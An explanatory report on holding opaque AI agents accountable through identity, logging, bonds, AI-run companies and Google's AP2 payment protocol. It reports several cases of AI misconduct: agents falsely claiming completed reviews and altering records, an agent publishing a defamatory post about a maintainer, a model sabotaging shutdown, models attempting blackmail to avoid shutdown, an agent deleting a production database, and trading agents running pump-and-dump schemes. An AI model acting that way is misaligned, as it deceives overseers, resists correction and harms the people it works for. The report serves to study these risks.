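# External accountability for opaque AI models: identity, logging and bonding

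## Holding a model to account without looking inside it

External accountability for AI means making someone answerable for what an AI system does without examining its internal workings. It matters most for opaque models, such as today's large language models, whose internal computation nobody can read well enough to say why they act or what they will do next. It relies mostly on identity systems, which tie an AI's actions to a person or a company; logs, which record the actions; and bonds, which set money aside in advance to pay for harm. Builders, banks and drivers have long worked under similar arrangements, and engineers and lawyers are now adapting them to AI systems that send messages, move money and change files on people's behalf.

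*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email assistant whose provider promises that it will write only to recipients on a fixed list. Suppose a law firm uses such an assistant with only Alice on the list, and the assistant emails a client's confidential file to a newspaper. The client will want to know whose agent it was, exactly what it did, and who pays.

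Several parties were involved in sending that one email. An agent is a model together with its harness, the software around the model that lets it take actions through tools. The model only produces text. When that text contains a request to use the email tool, with a recipient and an attachment filled in, the harness carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which produces the next step. The harness also stores the agent's memory and asks people for approval where the set-up requires it. The trace is the ordered record of the tool calls, their arguments, their results and the approvals. Because tool calls usually pass through one point in the harness, software at that point can record them without any change to the tools.

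The developer is the company that trained the model. The provider operates the agent and offers it to users, and is sometimes also the developer. The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for, here the law firm.

The answer to the third question currently depends mostly on contracts and goodwill. Hua and colleagues point out that OpenAI's business terms of May 2025 and Anthropic's commercial terms of June 2025 cap liability at twelve months of fees, with exceptions. When a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's production database, the company's chief executive publicly promised a refund, but as a favour. The client in the example is in an even worse position because she has no contract with the provider.

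### Why not ask the model?

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a model's outputs by studying the computations inside its neural network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and finds that these explanations are often incomplete. A researcher can identify one internal pathway that contributes to a behaviour and still not know whether others do the same job. Most current methods for tracing a circuit, the part of a network responsible for some behaviour, explain the choice of a single token (a word or a piece of one), whereas the steps that lead a model to send a file to a newspaper may run to thousands of tokens. Even when researchers have confirmed a mechanism by experiment, they may not be able to control the behaviour reliably. Barez and colleagues regard these as open challenges rather than fundamental barriers, so this part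 of the case for external mechanisms could weaken as the science improves.

Even if someone could read the assistant's model perfectly, the client would still need to find a responsible party with funds. Perfect interpretability would help to explain why the email went out, and perhaps to predict the next one. But the same model may serve thousands of other customers, and nothing in its weights (the numbers that training produces) identifies the law firm or the provider. Reading the weights would not provide any funds either.

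An easier way to find out what an agent did is to ask it. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable such reports are. They gave twelve models sets of files to review in five scenarios, and used the tool calls to determine which files each agent had opened. A file counted as opened if even one distinctive line from it reached the model, yet in 67.9% of 1,140 runs the agent left at least one file unopened. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent's final response was misleading. Most of the misleading responses explicitly claimed a complete review, and the rest didn't mention the gap. Runs with a false claim of completeness missed 58.2% of the checks for planted defects, compared with 32.4% for runs that opened every file.

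Those rates should not be assumed to hold for email. Smyth and colleagues used only five scenarios and made them demanding partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. User complaints are weak evidence in the same direction. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures in delegated work, counts 679 reports (10.3%) in which the agent misdescribed its own actions, but people who report failures are not a random sample of users.

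Self-reports can get much better, however. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) measured how often six models claimed success after a tool had failed, across 3,600 responses that human annotators labelled. The rate was 22.8% under the baseline policy, 9.3% with a plain instruction to be transparent, and 0.8% when the policy required structured evidence for the claim. The largest improvement came from tying the report to evidence, which is an argument for keeping the evidence. The client still cannot tell from an average error rate whether the one report in her dispute is true. Agents have also altered their own records in at least one real incident, the July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face.

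### Three mechanisms that need each other

Each of the three mechanisms answers one of the client's questions, but each is of limited use alone. A log without an identity might show that session 4417 sent the file at 15:40 but not who was running the session. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) write in the newsletter AI Frontiers that people harmed by untraceable agents have no recourse.

With a bond but no log, the money is there, but the client cannot show that the assistant broke its rule, and the provider cannot defend itself against someone who invents a breach. Who keeps the log also matters. *Notarized Agents* (2026) observes that activity is usually recorded in the agent itself, in the software that runs it or in the operator's own infrastructure, so the injured party has to ask her opponent for the evidence.

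Identifying who is liable does not compensate an injured person if the liable party has no assets. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), which proposes a system for binding agents to their owners, acknowledges that its protocol can prove who is liable but cannot force payment beyond the collateral locked up beforehand. A provider with few assets is what lawyers call judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay for the harm it causes, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful.

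Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, gives a slightly longer list of what law needs before it can work on agents: identified actors, traceable causes, attributable authority and, where money or serious risk is involved, available funds. The list adds authority, which changes who should pay in the email case. If a partner at the law firm told the assistant to write to the newspaper, the client's complaint is mainly against the firm. If nobody did, the provider has more to explain. One way to establish what was authorized is a mandate, a signed statement of what an agent may do, for whom and within what limits. It is something between an identity document and a log entry.

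### Hashes, signatures and commitments

Much of the technical work on identity and logging relies on a few cryptographic tools. One is the cryptographic hash, a function that turns any piece of data into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, changing even one comma gives a quite different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a teaching case in which a firm's mail gateway computes the hash of every attachment it delivers. If that hash matches the one in the agent's log, an auditor can establish, without reading the file, that the file delivered is the one on record.

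A digital signature uses a pair of keys, one that the signer keeps secret and one that the signer publishes. Anyone can use the public key to check that the holder of the secret key signed this exact message. If the harness signs the record "sent file to newspaper, 15:40" with the provider's key, the provider cannot later change "newspaper" to "Alice" without invalidating that signature. A valid signature does not guarantee that the record is true, because the provider can sign a false entry and anyone who steals the secret key can sign anything.

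A commitment fixes information now so that someone can disclose it later without having changed it. Before the assistant starts work, the provider publishes a hash of the list of permitted recipients. Outsiders cannot recover the list from the hash, but in a dispute the provider has to produce a list that matches it, so it cannot add the newspaper later without being detected. (Someone who can guess the list can test the guess by hashing it, so careful schemes mix in a random number first.) Similarly, the provider can commit to the trace by publishing $h_n = H(T_{1:n})$ at intervals, where $T_{1:n}$ is the first $n$ records and $H$ is the hash function. Any later change to one of those records gives a different hash. Hua and colleagues commit both the rule and the trace this way.

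None of these tools can detect an action that was never logged. If the agent sends an email by a route that the log does not cover, every hash and signature will still be valid. Zhao and colleagues therefore distinguish integrity (nobody changed the log) from completeness (nothing is missing from it), and test completeness by comparing the log with one kept by a different writer. In the teaching case, the agent, the server that issues permissions, and the mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, each keep a log. If an email appears in the gateway's log but not in the agent's, the agent's log is incomplete. The comparison would still miss an email that avoided all three logs.

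### Deposits, bonds and insurance

Suppose the provider wants to back its promise about the recipient list with $100,000. It can place the money in escrow, where a third party holds it and releases it only on stated conditions. The provider must then put up the full $100,000 before the assistant sends its first email, and the victim can be confident that the money exists. In some designs, a program on a blockchain (a shared ledger that no single party can rewrite) holds the money and pays it out automatically.

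A surety bond involves three parties and ties up less cash. A surety, usually an insurance company or a bank, promises to pay the law firm up to $100,000 if the provider breaks its word. (The law of suretyship calls the provider the "principal", a different use of the word from the one above, and the law firm the "obligee".) After paying a valid claim, the surety seeks reimbursement from the provider. Construction contractors typically pay 1% to 5% of the guaranteed sum for such a bond, and the most creditworthy pay the least. At those rates, this bond would cost $1,000 to $5,000, but it is unclear whether any surety would offer a provider of AI agents a similar price. If the provider defaults and the surety is also insolvent, the guarantee is worthless.

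Insurance differs from escrow and surety bonds in who bears the loss. With escrow, the provider loses its deposit at once, and with a surety bond it repays the surety later, if it still has the money. An insurer takes over the risk for a premium, which covers the expected loss plus capital, administration and profit, and it does not normally seek repayment from the provider. Insurance spreads the loss over everyone who pays premiums. This makes large losses bearable but somewhat weakens the provider's incentive to take care, unless the insurer prices or monitors the risk well.

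Writers on AI agents often use "bond" for any money or guarantee, including an escrowed deposit, that someone commits in advance and forfeits if a stated condition is broken. Proposals also combine these forms. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one with the email example) combines escrow with collateral (assets that the provider pledges as security) and an underwriter, a party that prices a risk and agrees to bear it for a fee.

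### Accountability without mind-reading, and where the comparison fails

These methods are old. The earliest known contract of suretyship is on a Mesopotamian tablet from around 2750 BC, and the US Congress first required surety bonds on federally funded projects in 1894. Clients can't see into a contractor's mind, but they hire the contractor anyway, with a performance bond in place. Doctors carry liability insurance, traders post margin, and online marketplaces hold a buyer's payment until the goods arrive. Werbach adds company registration and business numbers, which made complicated market actors visible to the law. Companies are perhaps the closest precedent. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that a court can hold a corporation responsible even when nobody can establish which employee did the wrong.

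The comparison fails because software, unlike people and companies, need not stay recognisable. Arbel and colleagues imagine a household assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to improve an internet connection and hires smaller agents from other companies to help. Three months later, federal investigators ask about unauthorised access to a defence contractor's network, and some of the software involved no longer exists. Hadfield and colleagues want an identity system that can handle agents that are forked, cloned or merged, and that works whether an agent lasts 20 milliseconds or 20 years.

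The ease of copying and deleting agents affects each of the borrowed instruments. A provider can delete the email assistant and start an identical copy under a new identifier with a clean record, whereas a doctor who loses her licence cannot return as someone else. A fixed deposit that seems adequate for one assistant seems much less so when ten thousand copies make the same mistake at once. It is also unclear what sanctioning a deleted agent would achieve. Most existing proposals therefore target the human or company behind the agent, which requires only what Arbel and colleagues call thin identity, a link from the action to a responsible person. They think this is insufficient because that person or company may be insolvent, abroad or unable to foresee what the agent does. They also want thick identity, a way to tell one AI actor from another as a lasting unit with stable goals, which is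 far harder to establish.

### Preventing, detecting and compensating

A mechanism may prevent a harm, detect it or compensate for it, and advocates of agent accountability do not always say which they are offering. A harness that refuses to send mail to anyone except Alice prevents the leak. A log of sent mail detects it when someone checks the log against the list of permitted recipients, perhaps weeks later. A deposit compensates someone for it. The categories overlap a little, since a provider that expects to be caught and made to pay has a reason to prevent the harm. But that effect depends on the provider caring about the money, so it is not a technical guarantee.

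Hua and colleagues leave prevention to other tools, such as approval requests and sandboxes, which restrict the files and networks an agent can reach. They argue that agents can be attacked in too many ways for anyone to prevent every failure, so somebody has to plan for the failures that still occur. However, if a program can check a rule from the trace afterwards, the harness could often run the same check before the email goes out. Zhao and colleagues recommend this for the teaching case, where the gateway should look for a valid permission before it delivers anything.

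The objection is correct but incomplete. A provider that can block a forbidden email should block it, but a customer usually cannot see whether the provider installed the check properly or kept it working after the last update. Putting the provider's money at stake gives it a reason to do both, and gives the customer some compensation if the check fails. How much the money can repair depends on the harm. A refund can fully repay a mistaken payment, but it cannot take the client's file back from the newspaper, and the client may receive only a sum that the provider fixed before anyone knew what was in the file.

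## Whose agent was it? Two incidents and the proposal for AI-run companies

Agents have already done harm on well-known public websites while nobody could say whose they were. In a February 2026 case, the owner eventually came forward anonymously. In a May 2026 case, the attribution is harder to check. Both cases are about thin identity, the link from an agent back to someone responsible.

### The agent that shamed a maintainer

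Scott Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to the project through GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. Willison (2026) thought the proposal was clearly AI-generated and saw signs that the account ran on OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents. Shambaugh rejected the proposal. Matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new code, and he had written up the task as practice for beginners. The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, then researched him and published a blog post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice.

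At first nobody claimed the agent. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh asked for help analysing its public activity, and a reader sent him a method. The account had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and the attack appeared eight hours in. Shambaugh took this as good evidence that the software was running by itself. But he could not tell from the data whether someone had ordered the attack beforehand, or who owned the agent. He asked everyone running an OpenClaw agent to check whether this one was theirs. He suggested that the owner send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts, which would prove control of the account while leaving the owner anonymous.

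Six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously. According to the statement, which Shambaugh reproduces, MJ Rathbun was a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. It ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company saw everything it did. The operator denied ordering the post or reading it before publication, and said that most of their messages to the agent were five to ten words long, including an instruction to answer comments without asking first. After the post drew complaints, the operator told the agent to act more professionally. The operator did not explain in the statement why the agent kept running for another six days.

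Almost none of this can be verified. Shambaugh had no logs beyond the agent's actions on GitHub, and he acknowledges that the operator could have made up the whole statement. He puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the post without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a person was pretending to be an agent. He also found a few clues to the operator's location but kept them to himself to avoid a witch hunt. A court might have ordered GitHub to hand over the account's details, but a throwaway email address would have revealed little about the operator.

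That week, the technology news site Ars Technica covered the story with quotations Shambaugh had never written, which an AI tool used by its reporter had invented. The site admitted the error, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility. An AI system had produced falsehoods about Shambaugh in both cases, but readers knew whom to blame only in the second.

### The flood of packages on RubyGems

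In May 2026, RubyGems, the public registry from which programmers download Ruby packages, received hundreds of malicious ones. Its maintainers removed them and suspended new registrations, according to OffSeq's *Hundreds of Malicious Packages Force RubyGems to Suspend Registrations* (2026). They also began tightening the limits on account creation. Existing users were unaffected. The maintainers could act against accounts without knowing who had opened them, but suspending registrations also shut out honest newcomers.

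Outsiders can often work out quickly what a package is for, because they can read its code. *GemStuffer Abuses 150+ RubyGems to Exfiltrate Scraped U.K. Council Portal Data* (2026), published by The Hacker News on 13 May, reports the security firm Socket's analysis of more than 150 packages, which may or may not belong to the same flood. The packages collected pages from British councils' websites and stored them in the registry. Many had few downloads or none, and Socket concluded that the packages did not appear designed to compromise large numbers of developers.

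Finding out who was behind the packages is harder. Outside researchers later tied the flood to OpenAI agents, but public package listings offer only weak support for this. OSV's *MAL-2026-8159* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists a malicious package called oaicx2721076. It dates from 7 July, about eight weeks after RubyGems closed registrations. OffSeq's *Malicious code in oaitest1778473828 (RubyGems)* describes another. "OAI" is a common abbreviation for OpenAI, and the digits in the second name, read as a computer timestamp, fall on 11 May 2026, which fits the date of the flood. However, anyone can put "OAI" in a package name, including someone trying to implicate OpenAI. Confirmation from the company, which could compare the packages with its own logs, would be stronger evidence.

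### Why an agent need not carry a name

Willison notes that OpenClaw is open source and runs on the user's own device. No intermediary between the operator and the internet gives the agent an identifier. If OpenClaw's programmers added one to the software, any operator could delete it from their own copy. A company that sells access to a model normally knows which customer is paying, but MJ Rathbun's operator had split the work among several companies, and someone who runs an open model at home doesn't need any of them.

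Operators also have little reason to identify themselves voluntarily. Arbel and colleagues point out that even people who mean no harm risk liability by using an agent, so other things being equal they will prefer that its actions are hard to trace. Pressure to identify themselves therefore has to come from the places where agents act. Shambaugh wants rules on AI identification and operator liability that platforms would have to enforce. Several registries for agents already exist or are under development.

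A reliable link to the operator would have given Shambaugh someone to complain to or sue. Determining whether the operator ordered the attack would also have required logs.

### Counting agents

A court that wanted to sanction MJ Rathbun itself would first have to decide what MJ Rathbun was. The operator kept changing the underlying model. A set of files stayed more or less constant, including a "soul" document that described in plain English who the agent was and that the agent could edit. The operator could not say when two of the document's most combative lines, about not standing down and about championing free speech, were added. Closing the GitHub account would leave the files intact, and anyone who copied them could start a second MJ Rathbun.

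This is the problem of thick identity, and Arbel and colleagues explain why it is hard. A copy of an agent may include only the model's weights, or the instructions as well, or the entire conversation so far, and it is unclear which of these makes it "the same" agent. A swarm like the household assistant's has no obvious boundary. Parts of an agent can change one by one until nothing of the original remains. Because the models are opaque, observers have to infer goals from behaviour, but two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals.

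They propose to draw the boundaries between agents according to their goals, and illustrate this with twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. But if both twins are content as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will happily confess to Betty's crimes and sign her property over to Betty before a court can seize it. The law should treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second. With AI systems, the law would have to distinguish these cases among thousands of copies.

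Researchers have limited evidence on how models treat their copies. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more when the researchers added to the prompt that the computer held the only copy of the model. Arbel and colleagues infer that at least some models extend their self-interest to their copies. The result fits that reading, but the researchers also told the model in the added sentence that it would never run again, and models may just have reacted to the more dramatic wording.

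### Why liability for humans might fall short

A court that can find the owner may not need any of this. Arbel and colleagues accept that liability for owners will often be the right tool. Apart from cases where the owner is out of reach or cannot pay, their main reason for wanting more is that the wrongdoer may be the one with the information and control needed to prevent the harm. If a Wal-Mart employee goes on a murderous rampage, it may be right to hold Wal-Mart liable, for instance because it ignored warnings. But the employee knows his own plans and can prevent the crime by not committing it, so the law also threatens him with punishment.

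Arbel and colleagues think AI agents resemble the employee. An agent's goals come from its training, the provider's instructions, the user's request and whatever it encounters while working, and no human controls or even observes all of these. An owner can take reasonable care and still fail to predict what the agent will do. Watching every step would cost more than the agent is worth. They conclude that the law needs a way to penalise the agent itself, which first requires a way to tell agents apart.

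### How an A-corp would work

Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AIs run. Suppose the woman behind the email assistant from the law-firm example sets one up. She files her name as owner with a public registry, and any later sale of the company takes effect only once the registry has recorded it. The registry gives the company a number and stores its public keys. (How public the owner's name would be is not entirely clear. Arbel and colleagues write that A-corps publicly tie AI actions to known humans, but also that a trading partner would not normally see the owner's name, just as a shop sees a valid card while the bank knows whose it is.)

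She then gives the company's master key to an AI manager, which can use it to spend the company's money, sign contracts and settle lawsuits. The manager can also issue tokens with narrower powers to other AIs, so that one may read email but not send it and another may buy things for up to $100. When one of these AIs asks the company's bank for a payment, the bank checks the signature against the registry and rejects the request if the token doesn't cover it. A payment that passes both checks is the company's own act. The company can't later claim that a subordinate AI exceeded its authority, because no such subordinate exists in law. The bank never has to work out whether today's AI is the same one as yesterday's. Websites already prove their identity to browsers in much the same way, and Arbel and colleagues see no need for a blockchain.

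An A-corp can own property and be held liable for harm in its own name. If the assistant leaks the client's file, the client can sue the company, and investigators can follow the signatures from the token to the master key and then to the owner. The owner normally loses no more than her stake. A court can reach her other assets if she was negligent herself, left the company with too little capital, or used it to hide a fraud.

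Without the certificate, Arbel and colleagues say, the A-corp has legally done nothing. That works well for a bank transfer, which needs the bank's cooperation, but an agent can publish a defamatory blog post or leak a file without showing anyone a certificate. Arbel and colleagues recognize that a voluntary system would fail people who never chose to deal with an AI, such as a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car. They would eventually require agents that act in public to register, and would require businesses and platforms to check credentials, possibly with joint liability for those that don't. In Shambaugh's case, the A-corp would have helped only if GitHub had been required to check credentials.

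### From shared money to shared goals

The proposal as described so far provides thin identity with good record-keeping. Its bolder claim is that A-corps would also produce thick identity, without anyone having to look inside a model or even count the AIs involved.

Arbel and colleagues assume that an agent needs resources to achieve any goal, above all computing power, without which it cannot run. In their scheme, the company holds those resources. An AI manager therefore has a strong reason to be careful about who can access them, because an AI with different goals could spend the company's money on its own projects or commit a crime for which the company is liable.

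They imagine one copy of Claude told to book a flight to Istanbul and another told to book one to Copenhagen. If the Istanbul copy holds the master key, it might let the other copy research car services to the airport, then let it book the cheapest car, and give it more powers only as it becomes more confident that their goals overlap. So control should end up with AIs that share the same goals. AIs with other goals can still do limited work in return for using some of the company's resources.

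Managers will make mistakes, such as giving broad control to two AIs with conflicting goals. Each AI would then have a reason to spend the company's money before the other does, and the company would soon run out. The companies that survive should therefore be those whose AIs work toward the same goals. In those companies, the AIs with the most control would lose the most from a damages award, so they would take precautions even if none of them cared about the law.

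### Does a model respond to the loss of assets?

The argument works only if an AI manager changes its behaviour when the company stands to lose money. Arbel and colleagues have put a simulation online in which language models respond to changing legal incentives, and they invite sceptical readers to try it, but they report no results in the article. Even a clear positive result would mainly show that a model takes account of a penalty someone has told it about. That would be useful, since an agent told to make a profit will presumably drop a trade once it knows the expected fine exceeds the gain.

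To be deterred in practice, the agent also has to learn of the rule while it works and estimate its chances of getting caught. It needs a goal that will still matter when the judgment arrives, perhaps two years later. An agent that manages a warehouse might have such a goal, but one created to book a single flight has no use for the company's money next month.

The owner can also weaken the effect. If a court takes $50,000 from the company and the owner pays in another $50,000, the AI manager can carry on as before. Owners can take money out too, and Arbel and colleagues concede in a footnote that an owner who doesn't share the AI's goals might pay out all the assets as dividends and close the company. They suggest that owners of successful A-corps might let the AIs use some of the assets for their own goals, as a kind of salary. Unless owners do this, it is hard to see what an AI with its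 own goals would lose through damages that it would otherwise have kept.

A model that does respond to losses may respond in harmful ways. As evidence that models pursue goals nobody gave them, Arbel and colleagues cite experiments in which models attempted blackmail to avoid shutdown. An AI manager that expects to lose its computing power might take more care, but these experiments suggest it might also destroy records or threaten the claimant.

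Selection has a similar weakness, because it favours companies that keep their money, and these are not always the companies that obey the law. Arbel and colleagues mention trading agents that developed pump-and-dump schemes (driving up a price in order to sell) without any human asking them to. An A-corp that did this skilfully would prosper until someone noticed, and it might also be perfectly coherent. Selection also needs variety. If most A-corps ran on the same few models, a shared flaw could affect thousands of them before competition eliminated any.

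### Can an AI abandon one company for another?

An AI could benefit from leaving a company that owes more than it owns. Arbel and colleagues say they will answer the objection that AIs could evade the law by switching identities, but the part of the article that answers objections doesn't include a reply to it. The closest they come is a footnote on whether AIs would start a new A-corp for every task. There they argue that registration and capital requirements would make this costly and that splitting up would disrupt the company's work, and they point out that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers.

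A taxi business may be a better comparison than AT&T. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a 1966 New York case that Arbel and colleagues cite on another point, a taxi owner had divided his fleet among ten companies with two cabs each, and the state's highest court declined to hold him personally liable on the complaint as it stood. An A-corp would be easier to divide than his business was. Courts can often undo a transfer of money made to escape creditors, but much of an agent's value lies in its instructions and memory, which can move to a new company in seconds while the debts stay with the old one.

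Requiring a human owner provides some protection. An AI cannot register a company itself, so it would need its present owner's help or a place in someone else's company. If the same owner registered a second A-corp the week after the first collapsed, the registry would show it, and a court could ask why. Switching therefore seems hardest to prevent when a new owner takes over the files. In each case, though, the registry lets a court find a human rather than the AI.

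### Replies to three other objections

Arbel and colleagues say their argument that legal penalties can influence AI agents does not require the agents to have fear, desire or consciousness. It requires only that agents act in ways that tend to bring about certain outcomes and adjust when the consequences change. They note that even bacteria change direction in response to nutrients and toxins. This answers the philosophical objection that a fine cannot frighten software, but it leaves open whether these particular systems adjust to a distant legal penalty.

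A more worrying possibility is that an AI might behave well for years while its company grows rich, then use the money against people. Arbel and colleagues answer that a misaligned AI would seek resources in any case, and that with A-corps it would do so where authorities can see and confiscate them. A legal way to prosper also makes rebellion less attractive, and other A-corps that profit from trade would have reason to help stop a rogue AI. These arguments assume that the AI expects to remain subject to the law. An AI that believed it could escape the law would have no reason to fear confiscation, and the A-corp would have helped it accumulate money. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that A-corps cannot solve alignment alone.

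Some fear that AI-run companies will come to own much of the economy. The proposal's reply is that without A-corps, there is a good chance that the profits from automation will go to the few companies that develop and own the technology. Governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money, and voters could limit their size or keep them out of critical sectors. This assumes that governments would still be willing to act once A-corps and their owners had become rich, which critics of AI oligarchy are likely to doubt.

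### Keeping the law on humans

Many legal scholars would hold humans responsible rather than the AI. Arbel and colleagues quote Jack Balkin, who thinks the key question is how to allocate rights and duties among humans when robots cause injuries. They also quote Ryan Calo, who saw little gain in pretending that the robots of 2015 had anything like intent. Maarten Herbosch argued in 2025 that agents still needed too much human guidance to make a good case for legal personhood, an argument that Arbel and colleagues say already feels dated. Lynn LoPucki goes further and would ban algorithms from running businesses, because he expects such businesses to be useful mostly for crime.

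The MJ Rathbun case supports the human-only view rather well. If the operator's account is true, the agent acted alone, but the operator had told it to reply without asking and could have required approval for each blog post. The threat of a lawsuit might have been enough to make the operator change that instruction.

Liability can deter even where an owner could not practicably have prevented the harm, though Arbel and colleagues would say that it deters nothing there and that this was an easy case. Under strict liability, which makes owners pay whether or not they were careless, people would still have to decide whether an agent is worth running, which model to trust and how much access to give it. For example, an owner could deny an agent access to a bank account without being able to predict what it would do.

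The disagreement has practical consequences because of limited liability. The A-corp's assets are ultimately the owner's investment, so damages against the company still fall on a human, but only up to the size of her stake. The scheme therefore puts less pressure on owners than full personal liability would, in the hope of putting some on AIs. That may be a good trade when the owner is helpless and the AI manager responds to incentives as the theory predicts, but it is a poor one if the manager doesn't respond or the owner could have prevented the harm by changing a setting. Arbel and colleagues say they would accept unlimited liability if experience called for it. A legislature could start with unlimited liability. It could adopt the registry, the named owner and the duty to check credentials, and leave owners fully liable until someone shows that an AI manager takes more care when its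 company has more to lose.

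## Signed permission to act: the Agent Payments Protocol

Even if a shop knows whose agent placed an order, it may not know whether the owner wanted the goods. Suppose a woman asks an agent to buy one pair of gold trainers and gives it her shop password and card number. If the agent orders six pairs, the shop sees the right password and a working card, as it would if she had ordered them herself.

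Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026), a conference report, mentions that the US standards agency NIST has seen people share too many of their credentials with agents. The identity company iProov worries about agents that can show a valid passkey (a cryptographic replacement for a password) when nobody has verified what the user wanted them to do. The card system currently offers little help because merchants, banks and card networks don't routinely share information about what a consumer authorised an agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

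Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to supply that information. The user approves a mandate, or signed permission, and the shop and the payment companies check the purchase against it before any money moves. Google has since donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys.

### The mandates now in force

Many descriptions of AP2 are out of date. In the first version, an agent collected an Intent Mandate, then a Cart Mandate, then a Payment Mandate (*Whispers of Wealth*, 2026). Google released version 0.2 in April 2026, according to *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of the protocol. The official documentation still described version 0.2 in late August.

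Version 0.2 has two types of mandate. The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. The Payment Mandate covers how much it may pay, to whom and from which card or account, and goes to the companies that handle the money. Each can be open or closed. An open mandate sets conditions for a purchase the agent has yet to find, and a closed one authorises a particular purchase. The rules may well change again, since working groups at the FIDO Alliance are still developing them. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the Alliance's payments group.

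### One purchase, step by step

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes sample records for the purchase of a pair of limited-edition gold trainers at $199, under a limit of $200. Besides the shopping agent and the merchant, the purchase involves a credential provider, such as a digital wallet, which supplies the means of payment, and a payment processor, which collects the money for the merchant. It also involves a "trusted surface", a screen that all the parties trust to obtain the user's consent. The trusted surface and every check in the protocol must run on ordinary code, with no language model.

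The agent first drafts two open mandates. The Checkout Mandate lists the product's ID, a quantity of one and the shop's name. The Payment Mandate sets the $200 limit and names the same shop as the only permitted payee. Both expire an hour after signing, and both contain the agent's public key so that no other agent can use them. The trusted surface shows the user what she is approving, and she confirms it, for example with a fingerprint. The trusted surface then signs both mandates and returns them to the agent, and the user no longer needs to be present.

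The protocol allows two kinds of key for that signature. One belongs to the user and comes with a credential that a third party issued to her. The other belongs to the agent's provider, in which case the merchant and the payment companies have to trust the provider to sign only after the user agrees. The sample mandates for the trainers name a provider's key. A mandate signed with that key records only the provider's claim that the user agreed, so it is weaker evidence if her dispute is with the provider.

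Next, the agent puts the trainers in a cart. The merchant signs a checkout, a record of the offer that includes the product, the $199 price and a 30-day return policy. The agent puts a hash of the signed checkout into two closed mandates and signs both with its own key. The hash ties both mandates to this offer, so someone who steals the Payment Mandate can't use it to pay for something else.

The agent sends the open and closed Payment Mandates to the credential provider, which checks the signatures and compares the purchase with the limit and the permitted payee. The provider may also pass the mandates to the card network. The Payment Mandate shows these companies the shop, the amount, the card and the hash, but not what she is buying. If everything matches, the credential provider issues a payment token, a substitute for the card number that works only for this purchase.

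The merchant receives the token and the two Checkout Mandates. It checks that the hash matches the current cart and that the product, quantity and shop meet the user's conditions, then asks its payment processor to take the money. The processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout and sends a signed receipt to the agent, the credential provider and the network. The merchant sends the agent a signed receipt for the order.

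If the user had stayed for the purchase, she would have seen the final cart and approved the closed mandates directly. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* acknowledges that an ordinary online checkout would often be enough in that case.

### The limit, the expiry date and the description

The spending limit applies to the total, so if the merchant added $5 for postage, bringing the total to $204, the credential provider would have to refuse. But the limit covers only one purchase, and a compromised agent might try to place two $199 orders under the same mandate. AP2 forbids the second order unless the agent has a receipt showing that the first attempt failed. The credential provider, the network and the processor may reject the second order, but AP2 doesn't require them to. This is surprising because the protocol treats every language model as a potential attacker. AP2 suggests having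 ordinary code control the agent's key, which would help if the provider has written that code well. For repeated purchases, the user can set an overall budget, and the company that checks it has to keep a running total.

The documentation is inconsistent about how to write a limit. It defines the maximum as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives it as 100.50. If one company read that figure as dollars and another read it as cents, their limits would differ by a factor of a hundred.

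AP2 recommends that a mandate expire as soon as the task allows. An hour is enough to buy trainers that are on sale now. If the user wants the agent to wait until the price falls below $100, the mandate may have to last for weeks, and anyone who gains control of the agent in that time can use the mandate.

The product description is the hardest condition to enforce. The mandate has to include the product's title, but the merchant checks only the product's ID against the IDs that the user approved. She can approve several, such as a red pair and a blue pair, and let the agent choose, but she can't usefully ask for a "comfortable" pair. Engineers can add new types of condition to AP2, but each needs an algorithm for deciding whether a purchase meets it, and a company that doesn't recognise a condition must treat it as failed.

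One request in the documentation is for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The price is easy to check, but somebody would have to turn "close" into a list of seats or a maximum distance. A merchant that is unsure whether it can meet a request can require the user to come back and confirm.

### What the records prove in a dispute

Suppose the user later tells her card company that she never ordered the trainers. The card company can collect the mandates and receipts, check the signatures and recompute the hash of the checkout. If everything matches, it knows that the holder of the approving key allowed this agent to buy that product from that shop for up to $200, and that the agent accepted an offer at $199. It also knows that the merchant and the processor accepted the mandates. Each signer records the time of its step from its own clock, but several parties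 sign, so a badly wrong time would probably stand out.

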